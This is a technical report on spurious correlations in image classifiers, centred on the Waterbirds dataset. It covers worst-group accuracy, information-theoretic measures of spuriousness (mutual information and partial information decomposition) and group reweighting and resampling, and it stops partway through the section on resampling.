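# Reducing Spurious Information in a Dataset and Its Effect on Worst-Group Accuracy: Reweighting and Background Mixing

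## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association in the training data between a label and a part of the input that does not determine the label. The standard example is a classifier (a program that assigns labels to inputs) that tells cows from camels in photographs. People mostly photograph cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so a classifier can do well on such photographs by learning the colour of the ground. It will then label a cow on sand as a camel. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a higher-stakes case, in which a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals place it slightly differently.

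Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, whether it comes from chance or from a third variable. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, read 65 of them closely, and found four grounds for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. They conclude that the label usually reflects what a developer wanted more than any property of the data. For example, ducks spend more time near water than woodpeckers do, so the background of a photograph is fairly good evidence about the bird. The correlation becomes spurious once somebody decides that the classifier should recognise the bird itself, whatever the background. The bird is then the core feature, the part of the input that determines the label, and the background is the spurious feature,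 which is associated with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on this problem uses Waterbirds, a dataset designed to contain a spurious correlation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, combining bird photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 with scenes from Places. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph, using the pixel masks included in the bird dataset, and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and gave the remaining 5% of each class the opposite background.

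A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The training sizes below come from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). The test sizes follow from the minority-group counts in *SwordBench* (2026), because Sagawa and colleagues split each class in the test set equally between land and water backgrounds.

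| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, meaning groups that are rare in the training data and in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. (Anyone checking these numbers against Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, will find the same four sizes attached to the groups in reverse order. Sagawa and colleagues' own count of 56 waterbirds on land settles the matter.)

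A land background predicts the type of bird more reliably than a water background does. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 98.4% show landbirds, while 85.2% of the 1,241 with a water background show waterbirds. A classifier that relies on backgrounds is therefore most likely to misclassify waterbirds on land backgrounds.

### Ordinary training and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the training set as it stands:

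$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of training images, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every image has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the total weight. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason ordinary training does well on average but badly on minority groups.

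Consider a classifier that looks only at the background. It gets every majority image right and every minority image wrong, which on the Waterbirds training set comes to 4,555 correct out of 4,795, or 95.0%. It knows nothing about birds. Worst-group accuracy is the statistic that catches it:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $n_g$ is the number of test images in group $g$, $\hat{y}(x_i)$ is the predicted label, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In other words, one computes test accuracy in each group separately and takes the lowest. The background-only classifier scores 0%.

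Real networks are less extreme, but the gap is still wide. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and got 97.3% average test accuracy with 60.0% in the worst group. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but what it learned from the rare images did not carry over to new ones. Ordinary training does sacrifice accuracy on the minority for a better average when the network can no longer fit every image. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training was 35.7% on the training set and 21.3% on the test set.

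Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background agreed with the label 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. When the same networks were shown birds on a plain grey background, all three scored about 94% in the worst group. They had learned to recognise the birds almost equally well but differed in how heavily the final layer weighted the background.

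Large pretrained models can also show a gap on Waterbirds without further training, as Roder and Schweighofer found when they tested several. Qwen3-VL, prompted to ignore the background, classified 86.5% of test images correctly, and 70.6% in the worst group. CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, scored 60.0% and 31.5%, though accuracy this low on a two-way choice may only mean that it cannot identify which species count as waterbirds.

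Papers define "average accuracy" in two ways, so such figures need care when compared across papers. The Waterbirds test set is balanced across backgrounds and the training set is not, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) use the same definition in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. Roder and Schweighofer report the unweighted percentage of test images classified correctly. The background-only classifier would score 95.0% by the weighted definition and 50% by the unweighted one.

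The term "worst-group accuracy" also has a looser meaning. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as accuracy on the minority groups, because this is generally the lowest for a model trained on biased data. It may not be the lowest after a repair. When Sagawa and colleagues overcorrected for group size, accuracy rose on the small groups and fell on the large ones. With enough overcorrection, a majority group becomes the worst, and minority-group accuracy then overstates the true minimum.

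Worst-group accuracy is also noisy. An accuracy of 75% on 642 test images has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The validation set, the held-out images that researchers use to choose training settings, has only 133 waterbirds on land, which raises the standard error to about 3.8 points. A gap of a point or two between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless it persists over several training runs.

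### Other datasets that recur

Dominoes is a synthetic dataset in which each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half, and the task is to name the vehicle. The digit is the spurious feature, and researchers can set how strongly it correlates with the vehicle. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, with 162,770 in the training set. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious feature. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 images. CivilComments contains written comments to classify as toxic or neutral, and the spurious features are mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or black. A comment can mention several identities, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across 16 overlapping groups.

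### Changing the data or changing the training objective

Halder and colleagues divide the remedies into those that change the dataset and those that change the learning process. Background mixing clearly changes the dataset, since it alters the backgrounds of training images until they no longer differ between classes. Subsampling does too, by discarding examples from the large groups until all groups are the same size.

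Researchers usually compare such repairs with two other methods. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. In practice, it keeps shifting weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss. Last-layer retraining trains a network normally, then replaces its final layer with a new one fitted on a small set of examples with equally large groups.

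The boundary between changing the data and changing the objective is blurry in places. Group reweighting, which gives rare groups more weight in the loss or in the sampling of training batches, can reasonably be counted as a change to the data, even though it can be written as a weighted loss. Sagawa and colleagues explain that minimising a weighted loss over one distribution amounts to minimising the plain loss over another, with proportions set by the weights. They implemented reweighting by sampling from each group with equal probability. Halder and colleagues also class last-layer retraining as a change to the data, although the earlier layers were trained on the full, skewed training set.

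A spuriousness measure is computed from the dataset before training and quantifies how much information the spurious feature gives about the label. Group DRO changes the training procedure but not the dataset, so it leaves any such measure unchanged. Yet in Sagawa and colleagues' main comparison on Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%. At most, such a measure can predict how worst-group accuracy changes when the data change and the training procedure stays the same.

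### Three senses of "trade-off"

Halder and colleagues reported "a novel tradeoff" between worst-group accuracy and their spuriousness measure, which is roughly the information about the label that the background carries and the bird does not. In their results, worst-group accuracy rose as the measure fell. The word "tradeoff" covers at least three different claims, and someone who read only the abstract could easily take it to mean the opposite of this result, that cleaning up a dataset lowers accuracy.

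- (a) Two quantities move in opposite directions, so that less spuriousness goes with higher worst-group accuracy.
- (b) Lowering the spuriousness measure lowers worst-group accuracy.
- (c) Worst-group accuracy rises while average accuracy falls.

Halder and colleagues used the word in sense (a), which doesn't involve sacrificing anything. The later journal version, Halder et al. (2025), *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, refers to "an agreement" between the measure and worst-group accuracy, which is a better description.

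Senses (a) and (b) cannot both hold for the same change to a dataset. Sense (b) could arise if, for example, we subsample every group in Waterbirds to the size of the smallest. This removes the association between background and label entirely, and leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier might lose more from the missing images than it gains from the balance, but one would have to test this.

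Sense (c) is compatible with (a) and has plenty of evidence, but on Waterbirds that evidence depends heavily on which average one uses. Kirichenko and colleagues found that last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% while the average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Roder and Schweighofer ran the same method on the same dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 90.7%, and the average also rose, from 93.6% to 94.3%. The two studies' training settings differed, but the weighting probably explains most of the disagreement. Kirichenko and colleagues use the weighted average, in which 95% of the weight falls on groups where the background gives the right answer, so a classifier that stops using the background can lose a lot of average accuracy. The plain average over a balanced test set favours a classifier that stops using it. The apparent loss in average accuracy on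 Waterbirds thus depends on how often one expects birds to appear on mismatched backgrounds, such as a duck in a forest.

Balancing the groups can reduce average accuracy much more on other datasets. On SpuCoSun, which has four classes and 16 groups, Joshi and colleagues found that balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 29.3% to 69.9% but lowered weighted average accuracy from 96.0% to 79.1%.

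The rest of this report examines when each of the three senses holds. For (a) and (b), this first requires quantifying the spurious information in a dataset.

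## How to measure the spurious information in a dataset

The simplest measure of spuriousness is the mutual information between the label and the background type, which is the average number of bits by which knowing the background reduces uncertainty about the label. For Waterbirds, the four group sizes are enough to compute it by hand. Its main weakness is that it does not account for the bird. More elaborate measures do, but they need a description of the bird as well as the background, and their values depend heavily on the quality of that description.

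### Mutual information from the group table

Entropy is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ before anyone has looked at the image:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for an outcome that is certain. Waterbirds make up 1,113 of the 4,795 training images, or 23.2%, which gives the label an entropy of 0.782 bits. If we learn the background type $B$, the remaining uncertainty about the label depends on which background it is.

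| Background | Training images | Share showing waterbirds | Remaining entropy of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 3,554 | 1.6% | 0.117 bits |
| Water | 1,241 | 85.2% | 0.605 bits |

Weighting the two rows by their number of images gives an average remaining entropy of 0.243 bits. The mutual information is the difference:

$$I(Y;B) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B) = 0.7817 - 0.2434 = 0.5383 \text{ bits}$$

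The background type alone thus removes about 69% of the uncertainty about the label.

If all four groups are the same size, half the images on each background show waterbirds. The label then has an entropy of 1 bit whether or not we know the background, so the mutual information is zero. More generally, the mutual information is zero whenever both classes have the same proportion of land backgrounds, even if landbirds outnumber waterbirds three to one. For a reweighted dataset, we replace each group's count with its total weight. A sampler that draws the four groups equally often therefore reduces the mutual information to zero without adding or deleting images.

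Mutual information is an average over all images, so a strong association found in only a few of them barely raises it. Suppose half of 10,000 chest X-rays show pneumonia, and a metal token is visible in 100 of those and no others. The token's mutual information with the label is only about 0.01 bits out of a possible 1, but a network may still learn to use it. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (2025) reports that networks learn spurious correlations mainly from a few key training samples, and proposes finding and removing them. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a small number of samples can make a model rely mostly on the spurious feature if that feature is simple in them and the core feature is complex. Group counts don't measure how hard each bird is to recognise.

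One partial answer is to report the worst association instead of the average one. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) scores each pairing of a class with a spurious feature, counts a score above 1 as bias, and takes the highest score as the dataset's "bias level". Waterbirds illustrates why the maximum can be informative. If we divide each group's size by the size it would have if label and background were independent, the ratio is 1.28 for landbirds on land and 3.67 for waterbirds on water. A single average over the dataset hides how much more lopsided the association is for waterbirds.

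A more basic problem is that mutual information doesn't distinguish good evidence from bad. The bird shares the full 0.782 bits with the label, more than the background does, yet it is the feature a classifier should use. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranked groups of features by their mutual information with the label in three datasets, one of films and two of acted emotional speech. Several of the features most strongly associated with the label were mainly spurious. Using only the core features or only the spurious ones also made little difference to how well the classes separated. Someone has to decide beforehand which features are spurious, because mutual information measures only how predictive they are.

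### Conditional mutual information

Conditional mutual information is the information two variables share once we know a third. Its value depends greatly on which third variable we choose.

*Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) holds the label fixed and measures the information that a network's internal features carry about the background. Without the label fixed, even a network that ignores backgrounds completely would look biased. Its features would depend on the bird type, which is correlated with the background in Waterbirds, so they would still share up to 0.54 bits with the background. Within a single class this indirect link disappears, and any remaining association comes from the network's direct use of the background. This is a sound way to examine a trained network, but it can't measure the dataset, since there are no internal features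 to examine before training.

To stay with the dataset, we can condition on the core feature $F$ instead:

$$I(Y;B \mid F) = H(Y \mid F) - H(Y \mid F, B)$$

This is how much the background adds for someone who has already looked at the bird. It comes close to what we want from a spuriousness measure, but it combines information that the background carries on its own and the bird lacks with information that the background provides only in combination with the bird. Separating these two kinds of information takes a finer decomposition.

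### Splitting the information into four parts

Partial information decomposition, usually shortened to PID, divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. With the background and the bird as sources and the label as target, these are:

- redundant information, which we could get from either the background or the bird;
- information unique to the background;
- information unique to the bird;
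- synergistic information, which we get only by looking at both together.

The four parts add up to the total information about the label:

$$I(Y; F, B) = \text{Red} + \text{Uni}(B \setminus F) + \text{Uni}(F \setminus B) + \text{Syn}$$

Here $\text{Uni}(B \setminus F)$ is the information about the label that is unique to the background relative to the bird. What each source provides on its own must also come out right:

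$$I(Y;B) = \text{Red} + \text{Uni}(B \setminus F), \qquad I(Y;F) = \text{Red} + \text{Uni}(F \setminus B)$$

Subtracting $I(Y;F)$ from the total shows what conditional mutual information mixes together:

$$I(Y;B \mid F) = \text{Uni}(B \setminus F) + \text{Syn}$$

Ordinary information theory gives only three independent equations for the four unknown parts, so it does not determine their sizes. One part has to be defined separately, and the equations then give the other three.

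The definition that Halder and colleagues adopted in 2024 comes from Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*. It considers every joint distribution $Q$ of label, background and bird that agrees with the real distribution $P$ on two tables, the one of label against background and the one of label against bird. Writing $\Delta_P$ for this set of distributions, the unique information in the background is the smallest conditional mutual information that any of them gives:

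$$\text{Uni}(B \setminus F) = \min_{Q \in \Delta_P} I_Q(Y; B \mid F)$$

If all three variables have two values, the distributions in the set differ in only two numbers. Suppose some photographs are blurred, so a waterbird may look like a landbird. The two tables fix how many waterbirds are on water and how many look like waterbirds, but not how many are both. That count is the first free number, and the same count for landbirds is the second. We vary these two numbers until the background adds as little information as possible to what the bird's appearance provides, and the information it still adds is its unique information. The problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one, although Bertschinger and colleagues warn that the computation can be harder in practice than this suggests.

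*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) uses a character called Alice to explain why unique information should depend only on the two tables. Alice can see one source and says that it contains something the other lacks, so she should be able to prove it. Bertschinger and colleagues turn the proof into a decision problem, in which an agent observes one source, picks an action, and receives a reward that depends on the action and the true label. The background has unique information if, in at least one such problem, an agent who sees only the background has a higher expected reward than an agent who sees only the bird. Neither agent sees both sources, so the result depends only on how each source relates to the label, and not on how background and bird go together within a class.

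That argument establishes only whether unique information is zero. To calculate the amount, Bertschinger and colleagues need two further assumptions. The first is that the amount also depends only on the two tables, so every distribution in $\Delta_P$ has the same unique information and only the synergy varies. The second is that nobody can tell from the two tables alone whether there is any synergy, so each set must contain a distribution with none. For that distribution, the conditional mutual information equals the unique information, which is the minimum in the definition.

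For someone who accepts the first assumption but not the second, the measure is still an upper bound on unique information. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that any other non-negative decomposition satisfying the first assumption assigns at most as much unique information as theirs, and at least as much synergy. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) therefore calls the quantity "minimum-synergy unique information". This bound is fairly safe to use when checking a dataset, because the measure may overstate the information unique to the background but will not understate it relative to those alternatives.

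### Blackwell sufficiency

The condition for zero unique information is older than PID. The statistician David Blackwell studied in the 1950s when one experiment is at least as informative as another for every possible purpose. In the present case, the bird is Blackwell sufficient for the background if we can imitate the background by looking at the bird and adding noise. Formally, there must be a table of probabilities $T(f,b)$, with each row summing to 1, such that

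$$P(y,b) = \sum_{f} P(y,f)\, T(f,b) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ and } b.$$

We look at the bird, draw a made-up background from the row of $T$ for that bird, and discard the real background. If the made-up backgrounds relate to the label exactly as the real ones did, we keep all the information that the background alone gives about the label, even if the made-up and real backgrounds differ in individual images.

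Halder and colleagues prove that unique information in the background is zero exactly when such a table exists. If the table exists, we can use it to construct a distribution $Q$ in which the background is drawn from the bird. This $Q$ agrees with both of the required tables, and under it the background adds no information beyond the bird, so the minimum is zero. Conversely, if the minimum is zero, then in some permitted $Q$ the background adds no information once we know the bird. The probabilities of each background given each bird under that $Q$ form the table we need.

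Suppose, for example, that the two classes are equally large and that the background agrees with the label in 95% of images. The photographs are blurred, so the apparent type of bird agrees with the label in only 90%. The background then carries 0.714 bits of information about the label, and the bird carries 0.531. We can imitate the bird by reading the background and reversing the answer at random in one image out of 18, which lowers agreement from 95% to 90%. We cannot imitate the background from the bird, because random reversing cannot raise agreement from 90% to 95%. The bird therefore has no unique information about the label, and the background has 0.714 − 0.531 = 0.183 bits.

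If we sharpen the photographs until the apparent type of bird is right 97% of the time, randomly reversing that type in one photograph out of 47 reproduces the background's relationship to the label exactly. The background's unique information then drops to zero, although the background agrees with the label as often as before. Unique information is measured relative to the bird, so we can lower it by making the bird clearer.

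Bertschinger and colleagues point out that, as long as both classes occur, whether the unique information is zero depends only on how each source is distributed within each class, not on the class proportions. Training a network on more waterbirds of every kind may therefore change the amount of unique information in the backgrounds, but it can't reduce that amount to zero.

### Two hard cases

The table below applies the decomposition to Waterbirds, the blurred photographs and an exclusive-or, in which the label depends on whether two features match. The row for the blurred photographs assumes that errors in the bird and background features are independent of each other within each class. All values are in bits.

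| Dataset | $I(Y;B)$ | Redundant | Unique to background | Unique to bird | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, every bird recognisable | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0 | 0.243 | 0 |
| Blurred photographs | 0.714 | 0.531 | 0.183 | 0 | 0.115 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Waterbirds row is evidence against using unique information to measure spuriousness. Sagawa and colleagues assigned the labels by species, so identifying the bird is enough to know the label. The background adds nothing to that, so its unique information is zero, and all 0.538 bits it carries about the label are redundant. Its unique information would be zero whatever the group proportions, even if the background agreed with the label in every image or in only half of them.

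Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks' worst-group accuracy drops steeply across those datasets as agreement between background and label rises from 50% to 100%. Plain mutual information would at least have ranked the datasets correctly, since it rises from zero to the full entropy of the label over the same range.

Unique information can mislead because it describes what an ideal classifier would need, whereas a network uses whichever features it learns first. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. The paper sets both properties in artificial datasets and measures how far a trained classifier's reliance on each feature departs from that of an optimal classifier. A spuriousness measure computed from probabilities covers only predictivity,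 so the entries in the table above would be the same even if a patch of blue were far more available than the shape of a beak.

The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* isolates the same problem in text. It describes training a classifier to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. Language and text type each determine the label completely, so each carries one bit, all of it redundant, and the dataset gives no reason to prefer either. Testing the classifier on Spanish prose and English code then shows which feature it follows. The result can depend on the training method. With an explicit instruction to distinguish code from prose, fine-tuning the model's own parameters made it follow the text type, but training only a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal features, did not. The dataset was the same both times, so no measure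 computed from it alone could have predicted the difference.

Halder and colleagues argue that positive unique information makes the background "indispensable" for predicting the label and so pushes a model to use it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that a network will ignore the background when the unique information is zero.

The exclusive-or is hard for a different reason. Suppose we relabel a balanced set of bird photographs by whether the bird is in its usual surroundings. The background alone no longer predicts the label, since half the photographs with water show a bird that belongs there and half show one that doesn't. The bird alone doesn't predict it either. Together they determine the label, so the whole bit is synergistic. Conditional mutual information would attribute all of it to the background, whereas unique information attributes none. This is because each feature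 alone is independent of the label, so one of the distributions the definition permits makes all three variables independent, and under that distribution the background adds no information about the label.

Whether zero is the right answer here depends on the task. For the question about surroundings, the background is legitimate evidence, so it would be wrong to call it spurious. But the same pattern could arise by accident in a dataset where the background should be irrelevant, and a classifier could learn to rely on the combination. A measure based only on unique information would not detect this.

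### Estimating the parts from images

A photograph is made of pixels and has no separate variable for "the bird". Two photographs of the same gull hardly ever match pixel for pixel, so we can't just count how often each picture occurs with each label. Halder and colleagues therefore built an estimator, the Spuriousness Disentangler, that first assigns each picture to one of a small number of types. It works in five steps.

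1. Separate the core and spurious parts of each image. For Waterbirds, Halder and colleagues used the pixel masks to cut the bird out of its background. For Dominoes, they took the half with the vehicle and the half with the digit.
2. Compress each part with an autoencoder, a network that learns to squeeze an image into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the image from them. The core and spurious parts are compressed separately. For Dominoes, the list has ten numbers, down from 3,072 colour values.
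3. Sort the compressed images into clusters, so that each image ends up with one cluster number for its core part and another for its spurious part.
4. Count how often each combination of core cluster, spurious cluster and label occurs, and treat the proportions as probabilities.
5. Solve the convex problem for these probabilities, which yields all four parts. Halder and colleagues used dit, an open-source package for information theory.

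They combined compression and clustering in one network. First they trained it only to reconstruct images, for 150 passes through the data on Waterbirds. They then placed the initial cluster centres with k-means, a standard clustering method, and continued training with a combined loss:

$$L = L_r + \gamma L_c$$

The reconstruction loss $L_r$ is the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstructed image, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the clustering loss $L_c$. To compute $L_c$, the network gives image $i$ a degree of membership in each cluster $j$, depending on the distance between the compressed image $z_i$ and the cluster centre $\mu_j$:

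$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert z_i - \mu_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_k (1 + \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The target is a second set of memberships $p_{ij}$. Each $p_{ij}$ is $q_{ij}$ squared, divided by the cluster's total membership and rescaled so that each image's memberships sum to 1. Squaring makes strong memberships stronger and weak ones weaker, while the division keeps large clusters from absorbing too many images. The loss $L_c$ is the divergence between the two sets, so training pulls each image towards the cluster it already fits best.

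The method requires knowing which part of the image is core and which is spurious, and being able to separate them. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always straightforward. Waterbirds is unusually easy because the bird dataset includes masks, but even there, cutting out the bird can leave a hole in its shape, which may give information about the species. Without masks, a possible alternative is to separate the two within a pretrained network's features. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that removing the spurious features from several such networks on Waterbirds was difficult even with full knowledge of what those features were, because they were entangled with the core ones.

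The clusters must also keep whatever is relevant to the label, and nothing in the procedure ensures this. The autoencoder learns to reproduce pixels without ever receiving the labels. The features that account for most of the pixels in a cut-out bird, such as its size, pose and overall brightness, are not necessarily the ones that separate a gull from a crow, so the ten clusters may well group birds by pose.

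Poor background clusters lower the estimate of unique information in the background, while poor bird clusters raise it, for the same reason as in the blurred photographs. With perfect bird clusters, the correct value for Waterbirds is zero, so any clearly positive estimate reflects information lost in clustering. This loss can be very large. In the 2024 estimates for the unbalanced Waterbirds data, the bird clusters hold less than 0.01 of the label's 0.78 bits.

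This means the estimate measures the information that the background carries beyond a crude description of the bird, which is a different quantity from the one in the theory. It could still be useful, because a network early in training also has only a crude description of the bird. If an autoencoder's clusters resemble that description, the estimate might reflect availability in a way that the exact value does not. But this would be an empirical finding about a particular autoencoder, and the theorem about Blackwell sufficiency does not support it.

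Counting introduces a further error. With ten core clusters, ten spurious clusters and two labels, there are 200 possible combinations. Dominoes 1.0, the more evenly distributed of two versions that Halder and colleagues made, has 10,000 training images, or 50 per combination on average. A rare group such as the 56 waterbirds on land would leave many combinations empty. Small counts also create the appearance of information where none exists. When $k$ clusters are truly independent of $m$ labels, the mutual information estimated from $n$ images is still about

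$$\frac{(k-1)(m-1)}{2 n \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

on average. For ten background clusters and two labels, this comes to 0.0014 bits with all 4,795 Waterbirds images, and 0.029 bits with the 224 that remain after subsampling. Mutual information is the upper limit for unique information, so differences of this size between a full and a subsampled dataset may be pure noise. Halder and colleagues themselves caution that a small change in the dataset can greatly affect the estimates.

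Given these difficulties, the group table is a good choice when the group of every image is known. It requires no autoencoder, and its result for Waterbirds is exact. The estimator is more useful for a repair that changes the images. If we blend land and water into a single picture, "land" and "water" no longer describe the backgrounds, and we have to check the pixels for any remaining difference between the classes.

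### The 2025 measure

In their journal version, Halder et al. no longer measure spuriousness by unique information alone. They keep the four-part decomposition, whose parts indicate whether an optimal classifier needs the core feature, needs the spurious feature, can use either, or needs both together. They propose a new measure based on this decomposition, which they chose by testing several candidates on simple examples and counterexamples to see what each captures and misses. The estimator still consists of segmentation, dimensionality reduction and estimation, and they applied it to six benchmark datasets, compared with two dataset families in 2024.

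The hard cases above give good reason to look beyond unique information, but the choice of a replacement isn't easy. Several obvious combinations of the four parts turn out to be older quantities under another name. Adding redundancy to the background's unique information, to cover the Waterbirds case, gives $\text{Red} + \text{Uni}(B \setminus F) = I(Y;B)$, which is plain mutual information. Adding synergy, to cover the exclusive-or, gives conditional mutual information. One might also compare the two features by subtracting the bird's unique information from the background's. But the redundant part cancels:

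$$\text{Uni}(B \setminus F) - \text{Uni}(F \setminus B) = I(Y;B) - I(Y;F)$$

All three can be computed without any decomposition. The decomposition is worth the extra work only if a measure weights the parts in a way that can't be computed without it, and those weights then need their own justification. In the dataset of Spanish code and English prose, the two features have identical probabilities, so any measure built from the four parts must give the same result whichever feature we call spurious, unless it treats the labels "core" and "spurious" differently by design.

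### Can any decomposition satisfy all the axioms?

Bertschinger and colleagues' definition is one of many. Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed the framework in 2010 with a different measure, and researchers have since added more than a dozen others without agreeing on which properties a measure must have. The choice can matter a great deal. For example, when the sources are two independent coin tosses and the target is the pair of results, Bertschinger and colleagues' definition gives each coin one bit of unique information and no redundancy, which seems right. Williams and Beer's original measure gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, even though the coins are independent.

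Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no measure can have all the properties one would expect it to inherit from ordinary information theory. They consider three:

- Non-negativity: none of the parts is ever below zero.
- The chain rule: if the target has two components, the redundant information about the whole is the redundant information about the first, plus that about the second once we know the first.
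- Invariance under re-encoding: renaming or reordering the values of a variable changes nothing.

The proof uses two fair coins, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and a third variable $X$ that records whether they landed differently. The target is the pair $(S_1, X)$, and the question is how much redundant information the coins carry about it.

If we take $S_1$ first, the second coin carries no information about it, so the two coins share none. Once we know $S_1$, the first coin adds no information about $X$, so again they share none, and the total is zero. If we take $X$ first, neither coin alone carries information about whether the two differ, so the first contribution is zero. But once we know $X$, either coin determines the other, so both carry complete information about $S_1$ and share the full bit. Changing only the order in which we list the target's components therefore changes the total from zero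 to one bit.

Any two of the three properties can hold together. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, for example, must have all but the chain rule. They prove that its parts are non-negative, and renaming values can't affect it because it depends only on probabilities.

This matters little for Waterbirds, because its label has only two values and can't be split into components. It could matter for a dataset with four classes. If the label were split into the broad type of animal and then the species, the redundant information in the two steps would not add up to the total for the full label. The dispute also doesn't affect the two hard cases. In any non-negative decomposition, the unique information in the background can't exceed $I(Y;B)$ or $I(Y;B \mid F)$. One of these is zero in each case, so every such decomposition gives zero unique information for both.

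A second theorem matters more for datasets with several spurious features. Matthias and colleagues strengthen an earlier result by Johannes Rauh and others, showing that with three or more sources, non-negativity and invariance conflict with another plausible requirement, that two independent sources should share no information about a target that consists of just those two sources. Their example adds $X$ as a third source to the two coins. Each of the three sources carries one bit about the combined outcome, which contains only two bits in total, so some of this information must overlap. Yet every pair of sources is independent and should therefore have no overlap.

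This conflict would force anyone who wanted separate figures for, say, the background, the lighting and a hospital's metal token to give up one of the requirements. Halder and colleagues avoid it by treating all spurious features as a single source. As a result, adding a feature to the spurious side can never lower the unique information there, and adding one to the core side can never raise it. However, their measure gives only a single figure for everything spurious in the dataset and does not show which feature is responsible.

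## How to reweight or resample groups, and how it goes wrong

In Waterbirds, the background carries 0.538 bits of information about the label because landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are rare. The most direct fix is to change how much each group counts in training, without altering any images. Several simple methods do this and reduce the mutual information between background and label to exactly zero. But they produce quite different training sets, and some can have almost no lasting effect in a large network.

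### Four ways to balance the groups

The textbook method multiplies each image's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad w_g = \frac{n}{K n_g}$$

Here $g_i$ is the group of image $i$, $n_g$ the number of training images in group $g$, and $K$ the number of groups, which is four for Waterbirds. Each group then has a quarter of the total weight, and one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Some papers leave out $K$, which only rescales all the weights by the same factor.

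Weighted batch sampling reaches the same balance by changing how often the network sees each image. For each place in a batch, the sampler picks one of the four groups with equal probability, then picks a random image from that group with replacement. Over an epoch (one pass's worth of training, or 4,795 draws), it draws each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 21 times, but draws only about 1,015 of the 3,498 landbirds on land at least once. On average this is equivalent to weighting the loss, but individual batches differ. With loss weights and batches of 32, about two batches in three contain no waterbird on land, and the rest contain one or more with a very large weight. The sampler puts about eight in every batch, which makes training steadier.

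Subsampling keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and a random 56 images from each of the other groups, so it needs no weights. The random images are chosen once, before training starts.

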